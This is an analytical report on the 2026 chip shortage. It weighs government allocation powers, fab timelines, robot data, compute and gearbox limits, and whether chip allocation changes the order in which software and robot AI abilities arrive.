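Their requests were mild. They wanted memory production in the United States and allied countries to expand faster, and asked the government to ensure that capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market". They also wanted faster approval when a shortage forces a manufacturer to redesign a regulated product, which could help carmakers replace LPDDR4. The letter does not mention the Defense Production Act, the law that gives the US president the most direct power over who gets scarce goods.

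The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order companies to put contracts needed for national defense ahead of others. Its definition of national defense goes beyond weapons to include protecting critical infrastructure. But the president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. That case would be hard to make for family cars or warehouse robots.

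The law would also have little memory to redirect, because it applies only to companies under US jurisdiction. Samsung and SK Hynix make their DRAM in Asia, and Micron makes most of its DRAM there too. Micron's main US DRAM plant, in Virginia, already serves carmakers. The law would become more useful once Micron's Idaho fab opens.

The industry group SEMI, whose members include all three big memory makers, soon wrote to the administration to oppose any attempt to steer prices or capacity. It argued that such intervention would worsen the shortage, and proposed long-term contracts and tax breaks instead. SEMI's objection is unsurprising because its members profit from high prices, but it is right that reallocating memory would not create more of it in the short term. Republican senator Bernie Moreno wanted the Commerce Department to put American buyers first, and warned that carmakers could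 suffer as they did in the pandemic.

The administration does not appear to have ordered memory makers to serve carmakers first. It has relied mainly on billions of dollars in subsidies for memory production, according to Insurance Journal's *Automakers, Retailers Warn Memory-Chip Shortage Is Impacting Prices* (2026). It also has a reason not to move memory away from data centers. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes memory as a critical constraint on AI deployment, and even the trade groups' letter called AI important for US technology leadership.

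The European Union has a more specific power under the EU Chips Act of 2023. Member states can declare a supply crisis on a proposal from the European Commission, which can then require certain chipmakers to fill orders for critical sectors first. This applies mainly to factories that accepted the duty in return for public support. Infineon, which makes power chips, accepted it when the Commission approved €920 million in German aid for its new Dresden fab. The rule could therefore help a buyer of power chips, but not a buyer of DRAM, because none of the three big DRAM makers produces it in the EU. The critical sectors include energy, health and transport, but it is unclear whether a carmaker would qualify, let alone a robot maker. The EU did not declare a crisis during the Nexperia dispute.

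Governments can also press suppliers informally, as they did with TSMC in 2021, but makers of humanoid robots would probably get less help than the car industry did.

### How long the shortage may last

The table shows when chipmakers plan to start production or open new cleanrooms. Each new fab then needs one or two years to reach full output, so those that open in 2027 will help most in 2028 and 2029.

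| Year | DRAM | Advanced logic |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Micron's expanded DDR4 production in Virginia | More N3 from converted 5 nm lines |
| 2027 | SK Hynix's first fab in Yongin, South Korea; Micron's first wafers from Idaho | TSMC's second Arizona fab |
| 2028 | Samsung's P5 plant in Pyeongtaek, South Korea | TSMC's new N3 fabs in Taiwan and Japan; Terafab, if it meets its target |
| 2030 | Micron's New York fab | |

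SEMI expects memory capacity to grow by about 19% a year and AI demand to grow faster. Suppose DRAM makers have 100 units of wafer capacity and use 23 for HBM, as estimated earlier for 2026. A year later they would have 119. If HBM production grew by 70%, the rate at which Nvidia expects its sales to grow next fiscal year, it would use 39 units and leave 80 for everything else, up from 77. If HBM production doubled, it would leave 73. Part of Nvidia's growth comes from higher prices, so 70% is probably too high for HBM wafers, but even 50% growth would leave only about 10% more capacity for everything else. Carmakers and robot makers would have to share that capacity with makers of phones, PCs and a growing number of servers.

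These figures fit the forecasts that memory will stay scarce beyond 2027 and perhaps until 2028. The N3 shortage should last about as long, since TSMC expects a tighter market in 2027 than in 2026 and two of its new fabs won't open until 2028.

A fall in demand could end the shortage sooner. The financial site 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November 2026. There is little sign so far that the drop has changed spending plans. Nvidia's supply commitments were still growing in November, when it also announced its agreement with Kinsus to expand substrate production. But companies negotiate such contracts over months, so these may reflect how confident they were in the summer. The fabs due in 2027 are already under construction, and their owners are unlikely to abandon them.

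If investors became less willing to finance AI labs and data centers, chip orders would probably fall before chipmakers stopped adding capacity. The new capacity would then arrive while demand was weakening, as happened after 2022, and carmakers and robot makers could get chips more easily and at lower prices well before 2028.

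## Whether chips are what holds robots back

A chip shortage delays robots only if robot makers have everything else they need, including training data, gearboxes, batteries, hands that can feel what they hold and software that rarely fails. If one of these is scarcer than chips, filling every robot maker's chip orders would do little to reduce the delay.

### How to find the limiting input

Suppose a factory builds robots that each need one computer and 30 gearboxes. With 500 computers and 9,000 gearboxes, it can build 300 robots. Another 3,000 gearboxes would let it build 100 more, while extra computers alone would add none. Gearboxes are therefore the binding constraint, the input that limits output. With more than 15,000 gearboxes, the factory would run out of computers first, and computers would become the constraint.

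This test works well for the number of robots companies can build. It is harder to apply to what a robot can do, because an ability doesn't require a fixed set of parts and developers can partly replace one input with another. For example, a developer with few recordings of real tasks can use extra computing power to simulate more. The best test for abilities is to give developers more of one input and see how much their robots improve.

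### Computing power for training

Most leading developers now start from a foundation model, a large AI model that they train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it took to train 26 models that had handled objects with real robots. In mid-2025, training the largest robot models typically took about 1% as many operations as training the leading models in other fields.

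| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (language model, xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 (language model, OpenAI) | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 42% |
| GR00T-N1.5 (robot model, Nvidia) | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.12% |
| Helix (robot model, Figure AI) | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² | 0.02% |
| π0.5 (robot model, Physical Intelligence) | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.01% |

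The gaps in the table are wider than the 1% figure implies because Epoch AI compared the trends for the two groups, and Grok 4 was above its trend. The robot figures also include the compute used to train any language or vision model the developers built on. The most compute used for robot-specific training was only about 10²³ FLOP, for GR00T-N1.5.

Training a model the size of GR00T-N1.5 takes few accelerators. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 1,000 of them running at 40% of that speed could train such a model in 17 days.

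Epoch AI argues that chips are not the main obstacle, because some companies that build robot models also build far larger language models and could have used more compute on their robots if it would have made them much better. But a company may keep scarce accelerators for products that already earn money, and startups like Physical Intelligence and Figure AI do not have a frontier lab's computers.

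The estimates also leave out the compute used to make training data. Nvidia trained GR00T-N1, an earlier version, partly on data from its Cosmos models, which generate video of simulated scenes. Training the largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 20 times as much as training GR00T-N1. Epoch AI also left out Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics because it could not estimate the model's compute precisely enough.

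Robot developers have scaled up since then. By early December 2026 the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot were also working on models for robots, according to a Financial Times report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Labs that already train large language models could quickly narrow the gap if they found a good use for the compute.

### Why robot data is scarce

Language models learned from trillions of words already on the internet. Physical Intelligence's researchers explain in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that no similar record of robot actions existed, so robot developers must create their own data.

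The startup Generalist AI gives people wearable pincers that record their movements and what they see as they work. By April 2026 it had more than half a million hours of recordings. A person talking nonstop for 500,000 hours at 150 words a minute would say 4.5 billion words, less than half a percent of a trillion. This comparison is crude, since an hour of video and hand movements contains far more detail than an hour of speech.

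But much of that detail repeats. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the moments in a robot recording are so alike that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. *Mind to Hand* (2025) applies a formula from language models in which each repetition of the same data is worth less than the one before, by a fraction of about

1 − e^(−1/*R*)

where *R* is a constant that researchers fit to their results. If *R* were 15, each repetition would be worth about 6% less than the last. Even endless repetition would then be worth only about 15 times as much as the first pass, so more accelerators cannot make up for a lack of new data forever.

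Figure AI's tests of Helix 2.5 show how much the right data can help robots. Its humanoids had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behavior.

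Generalist AI claimed in November 2025 that data no longer limits robotics. It had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding over 10,000 a week. At that rate, going from half a million hours to five million would take almost nine years, though the company was speeding up. If an hour cost $30 in wages and equipment, the extra 4.5 million hours would cost $135 million, which a large technology company could easily afford. Recording people at work also needs very few advanced chips, so developers could overcome a data shortage while chipmakers were still building fabs.

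### What happens when developers add data or compute

Generalist AI tested both inputs in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. To test model size, it trained models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted the next movement in a task left out of training. The smallest model soon stopped improving, while the larger two kept improving as training continued. This is some of the best evidence that chips could become the limit, because a developer that has enough data still needs a bigger model, and so more compute, to benefit fully from it.

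To test data, the company trained models on different amounts of it and then adapted each to 16 sets of tasks. The error followed a power law,

*L*(*D*) = (*D*ₒ/*D*)^α

where *D* is the amount of data and *D*ₒ and α are constants for each task. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. That is four times as much if α is 0.5, but 32 times as much if α is 0.2. More training data also raised success rates on real robots, in comparisons where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching.

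Other developers have found similar patterns. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) increased the training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and tested 25 tasks on three types of robot. Success rates rose steadily, and the trend was similar on all three. *WoW* (2025) tested a world model, which predicts what will happen around a robot. Going from 2 to 7 billion parameters improved performance by 19%, but doubling to 14 billion added only 6%.

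*RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a more careful test of how compute affects prediction error. Its developers trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters and recorded the lowest error for each amount of compute. They fitted several curves to the results for models of up to 2 billion parameters, then chose the one that best predicted the results for the two larger models. The best model size varied with the amount of compute. A developer can use a curve like this to estimate what a bigger training run would achieve before paying for it.

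*Physical AI* warns that a lower prediction error does not guarantee a more capable robot. The link between prediction error and ability is better supported for driving, where the survey cites an experiment with 500,000 hours of recordings. More compute reduced prediction error and improved results on tests in which the model's decisions affected what happened next. The best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data, so driving developers with more recordings will need many more accelerators.

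Collecting more of the same data does not always help. Generalist AI found that data quality and variety mattered more than volume, and *Teach and Grow* (2026) cites experiments in which new environments and objects often helped more than repeated demonstrations under the same conditions.

On three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), Generalist AI's GEN-0 succeeded 64% of the time on average and GEN-1, released in April 2026, succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 19% for models without any earlier training. GEN-1 had more data, more compute and better algorithms, so these results don't show how much each contributed. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, its successor, GEN-1.5, had been training for over eight months by August and was still improving. It succeeded on 59% of attempts at ten simple tasks after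 seeing one demonstration of each, and on 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task.

More compute therefore helps robots, and a severe shortage of accelerators would slow their development. But compute probably was not what held robots back in 2025, because robot models used little of it. Training a model with 100 times as much compute as GR00T-N1.5 in the same 17 days would take 100,000 H100s. At that scale, robot developers would have to compete with AI labs for chips.

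### What a robot can run on board

A more capable model is useful only if the robot can run it quickly enough. If a hand moves at one meter a second and the computer takes a tenth of a second to respond, the hand travels 10 centimeters before the robot can correct it. Humanoids therefore use small, fast programs to rebalance hundreds of times a second, while a larger model chooses movements less often. The larger model can also plan several movements at once. GEN-1.5, for example, produces sequences with 100 actions for each second of movement.

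Memory bandwidth limits the size of that larger model. Nvidia's Jetson Thor can read about 273 gigabytes a second. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company's π0.7 model combines a 4-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter model that generates movements. At one byte per parameter, the two models take up 4.9 gigabytes, which Thor could read about 56 times a second. If a robot needs ten decisions a second, Thor can read at most 27 gigabytes for each one, although its memory holds more than four times as much. Real speeds are lower because the chip must also do the calculations and share its memory with other programs.

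This supports Musk's argument for cutting the memory of Tesla's AI5 chip. But cheaper computers can have too little memory. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model did not fit on an 8-gigabyte Jetson, so Multiverse Computing shrank it by 60% to make it fit. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the smaller version scored 30.8% on one benchmark, compared with 20.5% for the original. Better software can sometimes make up for not having a chip that a robot maker cannot get.

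Batteries also limit on-board computers. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026), humanoids run for between 90 minutes and five hours on a charge. A robot that uses 500 watts, including 130 for its computer, would run for four hours on a two-kilowatt-hour battery. Adding a second identical computer would cut that to about three hours and ten minutes. According to DIGITIMES's *Humanoid robots expose the limits of chasing higher TOPS* (2026), chip designers are paying more attention to power, cost and delay than to the highest possible number of operations per second. A robot maker with this problem needs more efficient chips, which usually come from newer nodes, rather than more of its current ones.

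### Moving the robot's model to the cloud

Robot makers can avoid some of these limits by running the larger model in a data center. Physical Intelligence began offering this as a service in October 2026, as described in its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers upload their data, adapt a model and control their robots with it over the internet. The robot still needs an onboard computer for balance and for when the connection fails, but that computer can be simpler.

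Running robots' models in the cloud can also save chips, because many robots can share one accelerator and one copy of the model. By the earlier estimates, the logic wafers for a million computers like Tesla's AI5 could make 64,000 Rubins, or one for every 16 robots. The cloud would therefore save logic wafers if each Rubin served more than 16 robots. Rubin's eight stacks of HBM can supply about 22 terabytes a second, roughly 80 times as much as Jetson Thor's memory. If bandwidth is the limit and the accelerators stay busy, a Rubin might serve up to 80 robots, and their models would need only about a fifth as many logic wafers as onboard computers would. The savings would be smaller if the robots all worked the same hours.

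This would also shift robots' chip needs from LPDDR memory and on-board processors toward the N3 wafers, HBM and advanced packaging that data centers are competing for. But a robot maker that rents computing power from a large cloud company benefits from that company's priority with chip suppliers.

### Hands and reliability

More chips would do little for a robot's hands. According to *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026), a human hand has about two dozen ways to bend and about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it on one of these, but none combines both with human strength and durability. Companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robotic fingertip, but the sensors do not survive heavy use. An MIT professor cited in *Physical AI's next hurdle is not walking, but grasping* (Liao, 2026) also considers touch, force and control the central difficulty, not simply the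 need for bigger models or faster computing.

Software can compensate for some of this. Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers, and its newest models handle some unfamiliar situations. The company's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that folded laundry even though the training data contained no examples of that type of robot doing so.

Robots must also succeed almost every time. If a task has ten steps and a robot completes each one 95% of the time, it finishes all ten only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so even a 1% failure rate would mean three failures an hour. The robots did better in some long runs, including one where they packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, but these were simple, repetitive tasks.

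In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI of what robots could do, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that warehouse robots picked items with over 99% reliability, while Physical Intelligence's robots averaged around 52% on a set of difficult tasks such as using a key. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain did not consider speed the main problem, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. They identified the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining.

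Better training could improve transfer, so chips matter indirectly. But the experiments suggest that developers also need more varied data, and a robot in a home will meet situations that no dataset includes.

### How many humanoids companies could build

If robots became useful enough for companies to want millions of them, manufacturers would probably run short of mechanical parts before chips. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares the world's output of each major component with the number in a humanoid. The scarcest are reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a basic humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

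The table compares some of their estimates with the same calculation for chips. The chip calculation assumes each robot has one AI5-sized processor and 96 gigabytes of memory, and uses the earlier figures for TSMC's N3 output and world DRAM demand.

| Component | Humanoids a year if they got the entire supply | Share of supply needed for 500,000 humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 100% |
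| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 40% |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 33% |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 11% |
| N3 wafers | About 200 million | 0.25% |
| DRAM | About 515 million | 0.1% |

Other industries also buy these parts, so the real limits are lower. But at this scale, chips would be the tighter limit only if robot makers could get less than about 0.25% of N3 wafers or 0.1% of DRAM, which is possible if suppliers give data centers strict priority.

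Musk's warning that chips will limit production of Optimus could prove right by the early 2030s, because reducer factories do not need cleanrooms and take less time to build than fabs. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Those robots would need 2.5% to 7.5% of today's N3 output and 1% to 3% of DRAM, which robot makers might struggle to get, especially if data centers were still buying everything they could.

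But companies are not close to any of these limits yet. The about 50,000 humanoids expected in 2026 are a tenth of what the current supply of reducers allows. For now, sales are limited by what the robots can do. Few buyers use them for industrial work because, as Denain and Rivière explain, the robots cannot yet do much that is useful.

### What the computer adds to the cost

Even if a robot maker can get its computers, higher prices could reduce demand. By the earlier estimate, humanoids will sell for about $27,000 on average in 2026. If parts account for 70% of that price, they cost about $19,000. The top Jetson Thor module costs $4,999 after July's increase, or about a quarter of the cost of parts, so doubling its price would raise that cost by about a quarter. It would add only 5% to the cost of a humanoid that takes $100,000 to make, Todd's figure for earlier models in *How quickly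 could robots scale up?*

An extra $5,000 per robot would matter little to a company that uses the robot in place of paid workers. If the robot worked 20 hours a day for 250 days a year and lasted three years, the $5,000 would come to 33 cents an hour. Buyers of cheaper robots would notice it far more. Denain and Rivière report that basic four-legged robots now sell for about $1,600, less than a third of the price of the Thor module.

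The computer's share of a robot's cost could also rise as companies build more robots. Todd suggests that manufacturing costs might fall by 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar panels. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to a million takes about six doublings, which would cut costs by almost three quarters. If that applied to everything except the computer, a $27,000 robot would cost about $10,800, and the $4,999 module would account for nearly half of it. Expensive memory would then matter much more to robot makers, unless they found ways to use less of it.

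## What chip allocation does to the order in which AI abilities arrive

Even if all five premises were true, chip suppliers might not decide which abilities come first. A delay changes the order of two events only if it is longer than the gap between them. If software could do most office work in 2028 and robots could do most manual work in 2033, delaying robots by two years would widen the gap but leave the order the same.

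Let *S* and *P* be the dates when a software ability and a physical one would arrive if suppliers treated all buyers alike. Suppose that favoring data centers brings the software forward by *a* years and pushes the physical ability back by *b* years. The order changes only if

0 < *S* − *P* < *a* + *b*

The claim therefore also requires that the physical ability would otherwise have come first, by a small margin. Whether *b* is positive matters too, because data centers help companies develop robots, so giving data centers priority for chips could bring robots sooner.

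### Three senses of arrival

An AI ability can be said to arrive when it is first demonstrated, when it becomes reliable, or when it is used at scale. In a first demonstration, a system does the task at least once, in conditions its developer chose. The ability is reliable when the system succeeds often enough in ordinary conditions for people to depend on it. It is used at scale when enough copies are working to do a noticeable share of the job.

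A first demonstration needs very few chips. Ten robots with Nvidia's top Jetson Thor module need about $50,000 worth of computers at the July 2026 price. Doubling that price would add $50,000, a small part of a robotics team's budget. If Nvidia had no modules to sell, the team could run its model on a desktop computer next to the robot. But a company that wants to sell a million robots needs a million computers and has no similar workaround. Suppliers can therefore delay use at scale by years without delaying the first demonstration.

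Showing that self-driving cars are reliable can require a large fleet. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. A company whose cars have driven *n* miles without a death can be 95% confident that their true death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile, so it would need some 300 million miles to show that they are safer than people. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, 100 cars would take 60 years and 4,000 cars would take 18 months. A chip shortage that kept the fleet small could therefore delay proof of reliability. But 4,000 cars with 300 gigabytes each would need only as much memory as about 800 of Nvidia's Vera processors.

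### The order so far

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures software abilities by time horizon, the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

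Models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A model that succeeds half the time has demonstrated an ability but isn't reliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not publish time horizons for 99% success because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects these horizons to follow a similar trend.

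Driving has advanced further than most physical abilities. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Fortune reported in November that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That month California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, so they are reliable only within limits.

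Waymo is still far from replacing most taxis. It has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of the $5 billion it recently borrowed (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its target for the end of 2026 is 8,000 cars (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At 300 gigabytes per car, the 16,000 extra cars would need 4.8 million gigabytes of memory, about 0.01% of the DRAM the world needs in 2026. Waymo must also pay for the cars and sensors, hire people to assist them remotely and find enough passengers. Nearly half of the miles its cars drive in California are without passengers.

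For most useful work, humanoid robots have arrived only in the first sense. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Shipments averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half, so they kept growing after Nvidia raised Jetson prices in July, though they might have grown faster at the old prices. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) emphasized factories in August, but most of the third quarter's growth came from shops, theme parks and public spaces.

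| Ability | First demonstration | Reliable performance | Use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with checkable answers | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Research tasks that need judgment | Partly | No | No |
| Driving a taxi in selected cities | Yes | Yes, with limits | Beginning |
| Picking items in a warehouse | Yes | Yes | In some warehouses |
| Varied manual work by humanoids | Yes | No | No |

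Software is ahead overall, but warehouse picking and taxi driving have become reliable before some kinds of intellectual work. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Arizona in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Explanations that do not involve chips

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which is known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find it easy to pick up a cup, so they underestimate how much skill it takes.

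Software abilities also tend to come before robot abilities because robot data is scarce and software is easier to improve by trial and error. A robot that folds a box in 12 seconds can make at most 7,200 attempts a day, and someone has to reset the boxes. A company can run millions of coding attempts at once and let a computer check the answers. Newsroom America reports that this kind of training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but works less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

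A company can copy working software almost instantly, but it has to manufacture every robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with no limit on spending, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Mistakes are also more serious in the physical world. Todd expects institutions to demand that some robots perform better than people, as they do with self-driving cars.

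A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* says Waymo has working technology but will need years to make most taxis driverless. The speaker also describes a robot company that grew slowly even though its hardware worked well, and suggests that repairs, maintenance staff and low profit margins held it back.

The timing also counts against chips as the explanation for the order. Language models were already writing useful code in 2023, when chipmakers had a surplus of memory. Robot makers could have bought all the memory they wanted that year, but their robots were still far less capable.

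### Crowding out and the complementary effect

Data centers can crowd out robots in two ways. They can take memory and wafers that would have gone into on-board computers, or AI companies can use their accelerators for language models instead of robot models.

The loss of accelerator time is probably more important. The largest robot models of mid-2025 used about 1% as much computing as the leading models in other fields, so an AI company that split its computing in that proportion could double its robot team's share by taking about 1% from its language models. Chip suppliers have no part in that decision. The shortage affects a robot startup without its own data center more directly, because it has to rent accelerators at the prices AI labs are willing to pay. However, there is little evidence on how many robot projects have gone without computing for this reason.

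The complementary effect works in the opposite direction, because companies also use accelerators to train robot models and to run simulations in which robots practice. A company with more accelerators can make up for some of the data it lacks.

Accelerators may also speed up the research itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The evidence is difficult to check because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

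Suppose a robot breakthrough needs five years of research at the old speed. If AI made all of that research 1.7 times as fast, it would take just under three years. But robot researchers have to test their ideas on real machines, so AI might speed up only half of the work. In that case, the breakthrough would take about four years.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI labor sped up research about twofold before a shortage of computing power got in the way, and thinks computing power could still become the limit later. If it does, AI companies will have a stronger reason to keep accelerators away from robot projects.

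### Three counterfactuals

The counterfactuals below change who gets chips and keep everything else the same. To estimate how long a loss of accelerators would delay software, suppose that AI companies permanently get a fraction *c* fewer than they would have, while supply grows by a fraction *g* each year. They then reach any given level of supply later by

ln(1/(1 − *c*)) / ln(1 + *g*)

years. Nvidia expected its sales to grow by about 70% in its next fiscal year, so a 10% loss would cost about ten weeks. This probably overstates the delay to abilities, because better algorithms could replace some of the missing hardware.

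| Counterfactual | Software abilities | Driving | Manual work by robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every humanoid gets 96 GB of memory in 2026 | About six hours later | No change | Cheaper robots, no new abilities |
| A tenth of HBM wafers go to robots in 2026 | About ten weeks later | Possibly later | Possibly later |
| 100 million robots a year get their memory first, in 2034 | Perhaps seven months later | Possibly later | Use at scale up to several years sooner |
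| A government gives carmakers and robot makers priority from 2027 | Three to four weeks later | Some features in cars sooner | Little change before 2030 |

If each of the 50,000 humanoid robots expected in 2026 had 96 gigabytes of memory, far more than most do, they would need 4.8 million gigabytes in total, the same as Waymo's extra cars. If all of that memory came from wafers that memory makers use for HBM, data centers would lose about 0.04% of their HBM.

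Robot makers would get cheaper computers, and customers could still buy the older Jetson modules that Nvidia discontinued. Tesla might keep the original 144 gigabytes of memory in its AI5 design. But humanoids would not gain new abilities, because companies were already shipping them and most could not yet do useful work.

A much larger transfer of wafers from HBM to ordinary memory could delay the robots it was supposed to help. A tenth of the HBM wafers could make enough ordinary memory for almost 14 million robots with 96 gigabytes each. The world's gearbox makers can supply enough gearboxes for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, so nearly all of the memory would end up in other products. AI companies would also have fewer accelerators for training both language models and robot models.

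At 100 million robots a year, robot makers would be major buyers of chips. In 2026, memory for that many robots would have taken 73% of the wafers used for HBM, and the formula gives a software delay of about two and a half years. But nobody could have built that many robots in 2026, so a later date is a fairer test.

Robot production of 10 million a year by the end of 2030 is near the top of what Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a surge in demand. If production reached that level and then doubled every year, it would pass 100 million in 2034. If DRAM capacity grew by 19% a year until then, it would be about four times its 2026 level, and the robots would need roughly 5% of it.

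If data centers were using half of the world's DRAM wafers in 2034 and gave up all the memory that robots needed, they would lose about a tenth of their supply. With supply growing by 20% a year, that would set AI companies back about seven months. If memory makers served data centers first, robot makers might have to wait three to five years for new fabs. Robots would already be reliable in this scenario, and the memory makers' choice would decide how soon there were enough of them to do a noticeable share of manual work.

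**Government priority.** Suppose that from the start of 2027 a government made memory makers and foundries fill orders from carmakers and robot makers first. Judging by TrendForce's figures, buyers other than AI and cloud companies were due to get 60 to 70% of the memory they had requested. On the earlier generous assumption of 16 gigabytes per car, filling the gap for every carmaker would take about 1% of the world's DRAM, equivalent to 3 to 4% of the HBM wafers. This would set AI companies back three to four weeks.

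Tesla could also put AI5 chips in all its cars in 2027. That would take about 32,000 N3 wafers, less than 3% of the N3 wafers used for AI in 2026. Accelerators need both memory and wafers, so the delay depends on the larger of these losses, not their sum.

If the government gave carmakers priority for chips, drivers might get Tesla's AI5 chip a year sooner, assuming the report that its cars must wait until 2028 is correct. That would bring unsupervised driving sooner only if Tesla's current computer isn't good enough for it. Carmakers would also have less reason to leave out driver-assistance features for lack of memory. But priority wouldn't make memory cheaper, so buyers might still have to pay extra for those features unless the government also controlled prices.

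Robot makers would gain little before 2030, because they need few chips and most buyers are waiting for more useful machines. Small companies would gain the most, because they would no longer depend on a supplier's goodwill.

A wartime government could do more by redirecting whole industries. Denain and Rivière found that American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilized for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Car factories switched to making military vehicles. Even so, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. A government that wanted millions of robots quickly would have to direct factories and gearbox makers as well as chipmakers.

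### How fast writers on automation expect robots to scale up

Many writers on automation think robot production could grow enormously once robots can do most physical work. Most of them discuss factories and mechanical parts more than chips.

Denain and Rivière imagine demand for robots surging at the end of 2027. They think companies could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They name chips as a possible limit only for drones. This fits the chip estimates in earlier sections, since 3 million robots would need about 1.5% of TSMC's current N3 output and 0.6% of the world's DRAM.

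Todd is more optimistic. The world builds about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 135 billion kilograms. If car factories could turn half that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. Todd thinks companies might reach that rate in under five years. Without converted factories, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years of doubling every year.

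Todd gives a sensor as an example of a part that might run short, but treats computing as a cost, at up to $10 an hour for each robot at first. The supply of memory would also be a problem. A billion robots with 96 gigabytes each would need almost twice as much DRAM as the world demands in 2026. Even if capacity grew 19% a year for five years, they would need about 80% of all the DRAM that factories could make. A reader replied that a shortage of memory can shut a factory, which is true at this scale.

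*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* gives a reason chips could remain scarce even with very capable AI. Thousands of steps in a chip factory affect each other in ways engineers do not fully understand, so they have to process real wafers to find out why chips fail. The article suggests that even if AI could do any intellectual job and control humanoid robots, the growth rate of chip manufacturing might rise by only 20 to 30% over two to three years. If that raised growth from 19% to 25% a year, a billion robots would still need nearly two thirds of the world's DRAM after five years.

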